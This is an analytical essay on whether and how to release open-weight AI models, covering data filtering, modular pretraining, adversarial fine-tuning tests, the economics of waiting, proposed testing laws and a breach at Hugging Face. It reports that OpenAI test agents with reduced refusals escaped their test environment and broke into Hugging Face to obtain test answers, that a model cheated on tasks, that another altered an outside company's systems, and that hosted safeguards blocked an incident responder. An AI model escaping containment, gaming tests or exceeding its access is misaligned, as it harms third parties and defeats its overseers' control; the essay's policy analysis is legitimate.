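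Filtering also does little to change how a model tends to behave. When other researchers filtered abusive text out of training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to talk into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise facts come from a small number of documents, which a filter can catch, while rudeness or willingness to help a criminal doesn't depend on any particular document.

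### Knowledge in a removable part

Filtering gives every user the same model, which lacks the filtered knowledge. A developer who also wants to offer a model with virology knowledge to an approved laboratory has to train a second one, which is extremely expensive at the largest sizes. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAM, a method the company AE Studio developed with Anthropic to get both models from one training run.

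A developer can add a small group of extra weights, called a module, to the network for each sensitive subject. When the training text is about virology, the model uses its general weights and its virology module to predict the next word. Training then always adjusts the module but only sometimes adjusts the general weights. Knowledge of virology therefore collects mostly in the module, which the developer can delete after training. With four subjects, a single training run gives sixteen possible models, because the developer can keep or delete each module.

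Roland and colleagues compared each result with an ordinary model trained on everything. Their score is the fraction of its training that the ordinary model needed to predict a given kind of text equally well. A score of 1 means no difference, and 0.5 means the model is only as good as the ordinary one was halfway through training. In a small trial with children's stories, one deleted topic scored 0.61, compared with 0.65 for a model that had never seen stories on that topic, while the remaining topics scored 0.94. Scores for deleted subjects do not fall to zero because predicting any text depends heavily on knowing the language.

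In a larger trial with real text, GRAM did better than filtering when the researchers withheld the labels from half of the training data. GRAM held the model's score on the deleted subjects to 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering, which let the unlabelled text through. This is encouraging, since no developer can label everything on the internet correctly. Across models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deletion also set larger models back further, relative to ordinary models of the same size. Roland and colleagues add that the larger models were still better at the deleted subjects than the smaller ones in absolute terms.

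For an open release, a developer would delete the sensitive modules and publish the rest. According to AE Studio, Amodei's post of 27 July cites the research as a promising way to make open-weight models safer. But Anthropic has not used the method in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will. The test of whether the deleted knowledge could be recovered used only about half a million tokens, a six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. Roland and colleagues expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of the knowledge. They also don't know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

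### Why hacking is harder to remove than biology

Cybersecurity was one of the four subjects in the GRAM experiments. The module learned it from about 40 million tokens of research papers. The researchers then measured how well the model predicted the text of such papers, which is weak evidence of whether it could find a flaw in a program.

A model finds a flaw such as a missing length check by reading the program and tracing its input, using the same skills a programmer uses to fix an ordinary bug. If a developer filtered out everything that teaches these skills, the model could hardly program at all, and programming is among the main things people pay for. A developer could remove articles about famous attacks and collections of ready-made exploits, but a model that understands programs well may work out much of what they contain. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question. Anthropic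 warns that some dual-use abilities may be so bound up with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

Two other weaknesses of filtering also look worse in cybersecurity. An attacker who wants to break a program often has its code and can put it in the prompt, whereas someone using a filtered biology model has to find the papers that contain the missing information. Training material is also easier to get in cybersecurity. Organisers of hacking competitions publish their puzzles, and a computer can check the solutions, while testing a biological procedure requires a laboratory.

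*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) argues that filtering, though hard to get right for dual-use information, is still safer than relying on safeguards added after training. The evidence supports this for biology. For hacking, a successful filter would create a different problem, because the signatories of the July letter want defenders to have models comparable to the attackers', and a published model without the hacking module would be less capable. The developer could keep the module for approved defenders, but that would be vetted access to a closed model.

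### What OpenAI's worst-case test showed

A developer that can't make a dangerous ability impossible to restore can still test how dangerous the model becomes when someone tries to restore it. Ordinary safety tests examine the model as released, refusals included. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI also asked whether hostile users could train the model up to the level the company calls "High" in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In biology, High means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

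Wallace and colleagues simulated an attack by a skilled team that had good training software and millions of dollars for computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They removed the larger gpt-oss model's refusals, then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The model had access to a web browser for biology, and its cybersecurity training used 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

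The biology training raised many scores, partly because the model no longer refused. In OpenAI's own tests, it scored one point above o3 on one test and below it on the others. o3 is a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below High. In tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, the trained model did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than the open model DeepSeek R1. It still did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

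The cybersecurity training achieved little, and the model stayed below o3 on every test. In simulated networks, where an attacker must chain several steps together, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three quarters of the hardest competition puzzles. They add that this many attempts might be practical for someone privately searching published code for flaws, but would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

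OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either area, and the company released it. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might add slightly to what open models could do in biology. They had not given the competing open models the same hostile training, so they probably underestimated those models and, if anything, overstated what gpt-oss added.

OpenAI had also cut some of the biology material in the training data by about half and reused an older filter for dangerous text. These steps made no visible difference, judging by a comparison with o4-mini, a similar model whose biology data OpenAI had not halved. The model did as well in biology as its general ability would suggest. Casper and colleagues cite this as a failure of filtering, but halving the material leaves a model much more to learn from than O'Brien and colleagues' filtering did.

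A test like this is good evidence about an attacker with similar skills and tools at the time, but it can't set an upper limit. As O'Brien and colleagues say of their own attacks, somebody else may find a better one. Wallace and colleagues list several improvements they did not try, such as larger and more varied training sets, software that divides a long task among several copies of the model, and further training on the documents OpenAI had filtered out. Most of the failures in their hacking tests came from general problems, such as running out of time, mishandling tools or abandoning a promising approach. Better software around the model might well prevent some of those failures without any change to the weights. OpenAI could repeat the test every year with the latest methods, but if gpt-oss reached High, the company could only warn people.

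Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in comparing a new model with existing ones. Suppose a developer publishes a model that is slightly more dangerous than the best open one, and ten others then do the same in turn. Each release passes the test because it adds little to the one before, but together they may go well past a level of danger that nobody would have accepted in one step. Wallace and colleagues therefore want developers to consider the absolute danger as well. Özcan and colleagues object that the baseline keeps changing, and that OpenAI applied its own framework without external oversight. SecureBio helped with some of the biology tests, but OpenAI set the threshold and made the decision.

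Few developers have reported even this much. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of the ten most downloaded families of open-weight language models released in 2025. Six mentioned some selection of training data for safety, none mentioned tamper-resistant training, and only OpenAI reported what happened when it tried to make its model dangerous. The others may have run such tests without reporting them. Özcan and colleagues write that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss, without comparable evaluations. In 2026 SaferAI put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on hacking and biology tasks, and its developer, Z.ai, published no safety framework for it.

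## Whether irreversibility is a reason to withhold a model

Even after thorough testing, a developer will usually be unsure how dangerous a model is. A developer who waits a year can still publish the model if it turns out to be harmless, but one who releases it now can't take it back if it turns out to be dangerous. In the 1970s, economists worked out the conditions under which this difference is a reason to wait.

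### The value of waiting to learn

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) studies the choice between developing a piece of wilderness and preserving it. Nobody can restore the wilderness after development, but people who preserve it now can still build next year. If they may learn in the meantime how much the wilderness is worth, preserving it has an extra value that a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out. It can therefore be right to postpone a project even if its expected benefits exceed its expected costs. This holds even for someone who cares only about the average outcome.

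Economists call this extra value of keeping a choice open until more is known "quasi-option value", or loosely "option value". According to the OECD, which advises governments on economic policy, it arises only when a decision is irreversible, its effects are uncertain, and there is a chance to learn more. Publishing weights is irreversible and its effects are uncertain, but it is much less clear whether a developer would learn anything by waiting.

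An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose publishing a model brings benefits worth 10 a year for two years. There is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case it also does harm worth 60 a year. After the first year, everyone finds out whether it is dangerous, even if the developer has not published it.

If the developer publishes now, the expected result is 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 4 a year, or 8 over both years. Learning after a year that the model is harmful doesn't help, because the developer can't recall it. If the developer waits, it gains nothing in the first year and publishes in the second only if the model is harmless, for an expected result of 0.9 × 10 = 9. Waiting is slightly better, even though publishing would do more good than harm on average in each year.

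If the developer could recall the model, publishing at once would be best. The first year would again bring 4. The developer would then withdraw the model if it was dangerous and leave it available otherwise, so the second year would bring 9, for a total of 13. Being unable to recall the model lowers the total by 5, from 13 to 8.

| Assumption | Publish now | Wait a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The truth emerges after a year | 8 | 9 |
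| The same, but the developer can recall the model | 13 | 9 |
| Nobody learns anything in the first year | 8 | 4 |
| Someone else publishes an equivalent in the second year regardless | 8 | 4 |

In the third row, the developer waits a year, learns nothing, and publishes anyway, so the delay only loses the first year's 4. In the fourth row, the developer learns the truth, but another company's model does the same good and the same harm in the second year whatever the first developer decides.

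In *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, Traeger (2014) distinguishes the value of learning while waiting from the net value of waiting. In this example, the learning is worth 5, because waiting yields 9 with it and 4 without it. The net value of waiting is only 1, because the developer also gives up 4 in the first year. Someone who thinks only about irreversibility will count the value of learning but may overlook the first-year loss.

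Small changes in the assumptions can eliminate a net value of 1. With these numbers, waiting is better only if there is more than an 80% chance of learning within the year whether the model is dangerous. Even if learning this is certain, waiting is worse when the chance that someone else publishes anyway exceeds 20%. If the chance that the model is dangerous is 1% instead of 10%, publishing now yields 18.8 and waiting yields 9.9. Irreversibility is therefore no reason to withhold most models.

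The answer is different for a much more dangerous model. If the possible harm is 600 a year, publishing loses 50 a year on average. If someone else will publish an equivalent in the second year, waiting cuts the two-year loss from 100 to 50. The fact that someone else will publish anyway is therefore a good reason to release a model that probably does more good than harm, but a bad reason to release one whose expected harm exceeds its benefit.

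The example also shows a tension in the argument from irreversibility, which says that some dangers come to light only after release. If a danger appears only when many people use the model, the developer learns nothing about it by withholding the model. The developer can partly solve this by first selling access to a closed version, which it can switch off. This comes close to the 13 in the table if closed access brings most of the benefits. But the developer still won't learn what people could do by fine-tuning the weights.

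Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. If criminals break into a hospital because its staff lacked a tool that the developer was holding back, publishing the tool a year later doesn't undo the break-in. The 4 that the developer gives up has to include such losses.

### What a release adds

The harm of 60 in the example has to be the marginal risk, meaning the harm that releasing the model would add. If attackers could do most of the harm with a model they already have, the right number is much smaller than 60. The benefits also have to be marginal, since defenders may already have that model too.

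Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for assessing marginal risk. The assessor:

1. describes the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources;
2. establishes how much of this harm already happens without open models;
3. looks at the defences that already exist;
4. looks for evidence that open models add to the harm;
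5. asks how easily defenders could adapt;
6. states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

A model can write a fraudulent email, but so can a person, and a spam filter may catch both. To show a marginal risk, an assessor needs evidence that open models let criminals send more fraudulent emails, or more convincing ones, than existing defences can handle.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. They add that this doesn't make the studies wrong, but the studies alone show neither that open models increase risk nor that the risk is small.

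In their own preliminary analysis, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of automated searches for software flaws to be low. Other tools for this had long been available to attackers, and the researchers knew of no malicious use of an open model for it. They assumed that defenders would keep better access than attackers to the best tools, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. The analysis dates from February 2024, when Llama 2 was a typical open model. The six steps are still useful, but anyone assessing a model from 2026 has to repeat them.

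Kapoor and colleagues also say that their framework does not weigh benefits against risks or count what people lose when a developer withholds a model, and that it can't account for risks nobody has thought of. The last gap matters most for option value, because the reason to wait is the chance of learning something unexpected. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that a comparison on the day of release doesn't settle how much harm will follow, since later fine-tuning can weaken a model's protections, and it recommends setting explicit triggers for further evaluation. For an open-weight model, a later evaluation can help warn defenders, but it comes too late to affect the decision to publish.

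The marginal risk also depends on what the assessor compares the model with. Z.ai's model card for its open-weight model *GLM-5.3* reports a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench, a test of building working exploits. Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, scored 24.4%, Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, and the best closed model scored 78%. So the release added 30 points over GLM-5.2, 22 points over Kimi K3, and nothing over the best closed model. The closed model is a fair comparison only if attackers can use it for attacks. Kapoor and colleagues recommend checking how well the safeguards on closed models work, rather than assuming that those models are safe.

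The next developer can use GLM-5.3's 54.4% as the baseline for its own model. When OpenAI's researchers tested gpt-oss, they acknowledged this problem, that a series of releases can add up to a lot even if each adds little. The objection is weaker if developers also count the benefits, because if each of ten releases does more good than harm, so do all ten together. It is stronger against a rule that allows any release whose added harm is small, because nobody then checks whether the benefits justify the total harm.

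Harm may also rise suddenly. A beginner might be unable to complete an attack after each of nine improved releases, but able to after the tenth. An assessor would then blame the tenth release, although it would have been harmless without the other nine.

One remedy is to compare every model with what was available on a fixed date, or to set an absolute limit on dangerous abilities. But a developer who keeps to the limit after others have exceeded it gives up the benefits of publishing and prevents little harm. The limit is useful only if nearly every capable developer keeps to it.

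### When many developers decide separately

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) described the unilateralist's curse, which arises when several people can each take some action alone and each honestly estimates whether it would do more good than harm. Their estimates differ, and the action happens if even one of them thinks it a good idea. The outcome therefore depends on the most optimistic estimate, which is more likely than a typical one to be too optimistic.

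Suppose several developers each have a model that would do more harm than good, and each has an independent 90% chance of recognising this. A single developer would publish by mistake 10% of the time. The chance that at least one publishes is 41% with five developers (1 − 0.9⁵) and 65% with ten, even if none of them is reckless or ill-intentioned.

This calculation assumes that the developers make their mistakes independently. But they read one another's research and use similar tests, so they tend to be right or wrong together, and a mistake by just one of them is less likely. Competition makes such a mistake more likely, because it gives each developer a reason to believe that its own model is safe.

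The unilateralist's curse matters for weights because one release is enough and the other developers can't reverse it. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model after hardly any evaluation, even if another company would consider it too dangerous to release.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position give some weight to what the rest of the group would decide. But when OpenAI and Anthropic keep a model closed, that is only weak evidence to other developers that similar models are dangerous. Both companies sell access to closed models, so they have a commercial reason to keep even a harmless one closed. Other developers could learn much from their decision only if the companies also shared their test results.

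The unilateralist's curse can also lead to too much caution. If each developer could veto the others' releases, the most pessimistic one would decide, and many useful models would stay private. Developers should therefore pool their information and decide together.

Careful developers can also push one another into publishing. In the worked example, waiting stops being worthwhile if the chance that someone else publishes exceeds 20%. Suppose a developer has three rivals, each with a 10% chance of publishing regardless. The chance that at least one publishes is 27%, so the developer is better off publishing now. If all four reason this way, all four publish, although each would have preferred to wait if it could rely on the others to wait too.

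The rivals might change their minds if the first developer published evidence that such models are dangerous. There may be little time for this. NIST estimated that GLM-5.3 was only about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

### Z.ai's two-week hold

A developer can also delay publication briefly instead of withholding a model indefinitely. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would publish the weights about two weeks later, after further safety work. The model card says that the model's skill at cyberattacks had "developed faster than we expected" during training. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) quotes Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, as saying that, as far as he knew,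 no Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay before.

Customers could use GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's service during the delay. eWeek reports that the company kept the most sensitive exploit features for approved security partners and trained the model to reject malicious requests. This was close to the recallable release in the worked example, since Z.ai could still have changed the model or switched it off. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary arrangement with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models and have set no date for lifting the requirement.

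In the worked example, publishing now brings an expected benefit of 4 a year, so a two-week delay loses only about 0.15. Discovering a danger in time would save an expected 5 a year for nearly two years, so the delay would be worthwhile even if it had only a 2% chance of revealing whether the model was dangerous.

Delaying a release has option value because the developer may change its decision, so Z.ai's delay had this value only if the company was prepared to withhold the weights after a bad result. Z.ai announced the approximate release date together with the delay, and neither eWeek nor Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* mentions a result that would have stopped the release. If no result could have stopped it, the evaluation could at most have led to better safeguards, which people can remove from published weights.

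It's hard to tell what Z.ai learned from its safety evaluation, because the model card lists scores on coding, general ability and hacking but gives no results from that evaluation. The security company Irregular later tested the published weights in 13 simulated attacks, and the model refused none of the tasks, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). This doesn't prove that Z.ai added no refusals, because it had said it would still support legitimate security testing. But Anthropic found that fairly simple techniques could get around the model's safeguards, The Straits Times reports.

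Delaying a model's release can protect people even if the developer learns nothing from the delay, because defenders can use the time to fix flaws. Z.ai said its systems had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. It also offered to scan other open-source projects, according to Axios. But only 53 of the vulnerabilities were public when Z.ai announced this, and it was keeping the rest confidential while it notified the projects, according to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*.

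To deal with the other 2,383 flaws in two weeks, the projects would have had to fix 170 a day, and users would have had to install the fixes. Some projects may already have repaired flaws that were still confidential. Even so, two weeks is short. Researchers who report a flaw privately often give the software's maker about 90 days before they publish it. Once the weights were public, an attacker could use them to look for the same flaws.

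The delay was sensible because it had so few drawbacks, but two weeks was too short to protect much of the software that Z.ai had found to be vulnerable. Three months would have given the projects a more realistic chance of protecting it. However, it would also have kept the weights from defenders who wanted to run the model themselves, and another company might have published an equivalent model in the meantime.

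### Mandatory testing before release

Z.ai decided for itself how long to wait and what to test. Several American proposals would give outsiders a role in these decisions. In July, Amodei proposed on Anthropic's website that models be tested for cyber, biological and alignment risks, the last being the risk that a model doesn't behave as its makers intend. He would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, and use the results to judge whether open weights add to the risk.

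OpenAI also asked Congress in September for mandatory rules, including independent assessment and evaluation before deployment, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models.

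In November, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to certain models before their first release and again after substantial changes. The agency would have 30 days to review a model and could take 30 more. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before deploying the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

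Anthropic's draft bill would make it hard for the government to block a model. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to do so. The danger would have to be foreseeable, imminent and great enough to cause over $1 billion in damage or to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. It would also have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. These requirements would protect developers from arbitrary decisions, but a judge might not consider a 10% chance of serious harm foreseeable, even though it may be reason enough to withhold a model. The government could return to court with better evidence against a closed model, but a later order could not retrieve the copies of an open-weight model.

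Congress had passed none of the proposals for mandatory rules by late November, according to Tam's *United States*. The existing federal programme is voluntary, and the White House told companies in August that it would not cover open-weight models, according to *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* in The Straits Times.

MacCarthy thinks this exemption makes no sense. He points out that Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached an outside company's systems during a security test and altered them, and that Meta plans to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. He sees no reason the newer model should face less testing just because Meta intends to give it away.

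Opponents reply that testing an open-weight model is pointless, because anyone can remove the safeguards that helped it pass. MacCarthy answers that people can sometimes remove the safeguards from closed models too. That is true, but a closed model's developer can respond when it happens. A better answer is to test the model without its safeguards and after hostile fine-tuning, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

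The July letter's objection to "premature restrictions" is more serious. For most models, the chance of severe harm is small and a long delay would sacrifice benefits, as the worked example shows. A test that costs millions of dollars could stop a university from publishing a harmless model. These are good reasons for Amodei's exemption and for short deadlines, but weaker reasons to wait for demonstrated harm before restricting the most capable models, because by then the weights are already public.

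Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director, raised another objection. The Straits Times quoted him as saying that regulation would strangle innovation and be "obsolete 48 hours after" it had gone through the process. A law that fixed particular test questions or scores might well become obsolete that quickly. Congress could avoid much of this by requiring a test and leaving the methods to people who update them. That would give the testers a lot of power, and companies would try to influence them. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopolies, thinks many of the safety concerns are sincere. But he told Tom's Hardware, for *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, that OpenAI and Anthropic are vulnerable to cheaper competitors. Both companies would gain if the tests kept open-weight rivals off the market, so they should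 not set the pass mark.

Further training complicates all these plans. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai says every improvement came from later training. A test of GLM-5.2 as released would not have covered GLM-5.3's abilities. The American AI Security Act requires another review after substantial changes, but once the weights are public, someone unknown to the government can make those changes. Anthropic's framework covers only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, so it would miss a small company that made an existing model more dangerous. Testers can reduce this problem by trying such training before release, though they can't anticipate every method.

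Testing also has to cover models developed outside the United States. If American developers wait for test results while a Chinese company publishes an equivalent model, as in the last row of the table, Americans lose the benefits of an earlier release and still face the same danger afterwards. A Chinese developer is unlikely to hand an unreleased model to the NSA. American and British government testers did evaluate Kimi K3 in July, as DeepLearning.AI reports, but Moonshot had already published its weights, so the results could no longer affect the release.

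Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and include China. He thinks limited cooperation is possible because China also has an interest in preventing AI-assisted biological attacks. MacCarthy would use the American market as leverage by requiring every model sold or used there to comply with US safety rules. That would matter less to Chinese companies that mainly give their weights away than to those that sell services to Americans.

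An agreement wouldn't need to include every country to be useful. In the example with three rivals, the 27% chance that at least one would publish made waiting pointless. If two of them joined a binding agreement, the chance would fall to 10%, making waiting the better choice again. Few companies can train a leading model from scratch, so an agreement among them could be very effective. It would be less effective if many others could reach the same abilities by training a published model further.

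## What defenders need a comparable model for

Withholding a model also keeps it from the people who protect computer systems, and how much they lose depends on what they would have used it for. Nvidia and the other signatories of the July letter want defenders to have "comparable capabilities", which would serve several jobs that make different demands on a model. A company may want to find the flaws in its own software before an attacker does, or rehearse an attack on its own network. It may have to investigate a break-in, or build a detector, a program that warns of an attack when it starts. Researchers also want to study the models themselves.

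| Job | Must the model match the attacker's? | Does the defender need its own copy of the weights? | Do refusals get in the way? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding one's own flaws | The closer the better | Rarely | Often |
| Rehearsing an attack | Yes, if the attacker is a strong one | For tests on a sealed network | Nearly always |
| Investigating a breach | Apparently not | If the evidence must stay in-house | Yes |
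| Building and testing detectors | For the tests, but not for daily use | It helps | Mainly in the tests |
| Studying a model | It has to be the same model | For work on its internals | They are part of what researchers study |

### The Hugging Face investigation

Supporters of open weights most often cite a breach at Hugging Face, which the company described on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The attacker supplied a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in how Hugging Face's servers process uploaded datasets. One flaw was in a loader that could run code from outside, and the other was in the way the servers read a configuration file. These flaws let the attacker run commands on one of the company's machines. From there it collected passwords and keys, and over a weekend it moved into several of the company's internal clusters (groups of linked servers).

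AI agents carried out the whole attack, performing many thousands of actions from many short-lived computing environments. An agent is a model connected to tools, which uses the result of each action to choose the next without waiting for a person.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion because it already used a language model to sort its security warnings, and several of them were related. Its staff closed the two flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials. They found no tampering with the public models and datasets. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the only customer content the attacker reached was five datasets that appeared to hold tasks and solutions for hacking tests.

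The staff also had to work out what the attacker had done. The log of its actions held more than 17,000 events, some of them decoys, and reading it at one minute per event would take one person about 280 hours. Hugging Face first gave the log to leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and exploit code. The company wrote that the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* names Claude Opus and Fable among the models that blocked the work.

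Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model, on its own machines. Its staff used the model to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the attacker had touched, and separate the real damage from the decoys. The company estimated that this took hours instead of the usual days. The attacker's data and the credentials in it never left the company's systems.

At the time, Hugging Face did not know what kind of model had attacked it and wrote that it could have been a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model without restrictions. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* reports that OpenAI had been testing how well its models could build exploits, and had reduced their refusals to measure their full capabilities. The agents escaped from the test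 environment through a previously unknown flaw and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. Exame's *Como um modelo de IA chinês salvou a Hugging Face* (2026) identifies the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model.

### What the case supports

Some press reports gave GLM-5.2 too much credit. Shen's (2026) headline, *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*, credits the model with containing the attack (Zhipu is another name for Z.ai), and Fortune (2026) wrote on 20 July that Hugging Face had used it to detect the attack. Hugging Face credits GLM-5.2 only with the log analysis. According to EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (2026), that analysis came after the security team had contained the intrusion, so the model helped people understand a breach that had already happened.

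It did not identify the attacker either. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, describes how the attacker was identified. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. This is fairly good evidence that Hugging Face had understood what the attacker took, though its staff may have revoked those credentials before GLM-5.2 read the log.

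GLM-5.2 was also weaker than the models it was investigating. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that it performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol got the best result in one of the institute's tests, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, while GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. GLM-5.2 was still good enough for this job, which makes sense because an investigator only has to explain the commands in front of it, which the attacker had to come up with. Even Apertus, a Swiss open model not designed for security work, can analyse attack logs to reconstruct an incident, though with considerable limitations, its security lead Andrei Kucharavy says in Swissinfo's *Switzerland’s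 open AI model could help guard the web*.

An investigator's model needs to resist manipulation, because the logs it reads contain text that the attacker wrote. That text could include instructions for the model, such as an order to leave certain events out of its summary. NIST (2026) judged GLM-5.2 potentially more robust against this kind of hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested.

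GLM-5.2 was useful mainly because it accepted the material. A closed model would have done so too if its provider had switched off the filter for Hugging Face. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* reports that OpenAI added the company to its programme for approved defenders soon afterwards. If Hugging Face had had such access in advance, it might not have needed an open-weight model to read the log, but it would have had to send the evidence to an outside company. If that company had been OpenAI, Hugging Face would have sent the evidence to the developer of the attacking agents before either company knew whose agents they were.

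The case supports only the claim that a defender needed a model that would handle attack material and had good reasons to run it on its own machines. Hugging Face did not need anyone else to have the weights. Public weights were convenient in an emergency because it could get them without asking, but a private copy obtained a month earlier would have worked equally well. Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model checked and ready on their own infrastructure before an incident, and said that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

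Clem Delangue, the co-founder and chief executive of Hugging Face, wrote on X that all defenders everywhere, "not just a few selected ones", need more powerful models without restrictions, especially open ones, CNA reports. He has also argued that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more, according to The Next Web. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, the non-profit that tested GLM-5.2, calls this overstated. He says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", because attackers adapt faster than defenders.

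Papadatos does not dispute that Hugging Face needed a model that would read its log, but he rejects the conclusion that ever stronger models should therefore be published for everybody. The case gives Delangue little support for that conclusion, because the model Hugging Face used was already public and several months behind the best. Delangue also has a business interest in the conclusion, since he runs the main site for distributing open-weight models. But he is right that a list of approved defenders will leave people out, and Hugging Face itself joined OpenAI's programme only after the attack.

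Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, made a more careful version of the complaint, telling CNA that safeguards put legitimate defenders at a disadvantage if they restrict them while attackers can still get capable models. Hugging Face's defenders did face that disadvantage, but for an unusual reason, which was that the attacking agents' own developer had reduced their refusals for a test. A criminal would have had to trick a hosted model or download an open one, and the incident doesn't show how easily criminals do either.

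Nobody knows how often refusals block defenders. In *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, Ondrejka (2026) proposes that the US government measure how often models refuse approved defensive requests and how long authorised defenders wait for access to the best tool. He is the technology chief of a company that sells planning software to military commands and acknowledges a commercial interest in the rules he proposes, but the measurements would still be useful.

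### Finding one's own flaws

A stronger model helps most when a defender is looking for unknown flaws. Suppose an attacker's model can find 40 flaws in a program. A defender whose weaker model finds 30 of them can fix those, but the attacker may need only one of the remaining 10. With the attacker's model, the defender could have found all 40.

Defenders with a weaker model can make up some of the difference. A company has the source code and documentation for its own software, which outsiders often lack, although attackers also have the code when the software is open source. The company can also run the model on the same program many times without having to avoid detection. Neither advantage helps much with a flaw that the weaker model can't recognise at all.

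Test results differ on how much weaker the open models are. In evaluations by Graphistry and Semgrep, GLM-5.2 matched leading American models at investigating attacks and finding vulnerabilities, at roughly half the cost, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). The security company Irregular gave the model harder, open-ended research tasks. The model examined source code and built its own tools but solved none of the tasks, according to Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Both results are plausible, since a model can be good at recognising common kinds of flaws and still fail at a long search for a new one. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* recommends the model for code review under human supervision and for sorting reported flaws, but advises buyers not to treat it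 as a replacement for Anthropic's Mythos.

Companies that want the strongest model for finding flaws mostly use it as a service. Erik Bernhardsson, co-founder of the computing company Modal, said in Newcomer's *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger* that his company uses leading models to find flaws in its own systems, partly in place of expensive outside consultants. In June, security professionals protested the loss of Fable 5, a closed model that Anthropic had switched off. Their letter, *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, calls it essential that programmers and security teams have AI to find and fix flaws in new code and in decades of old code before adversaries do.

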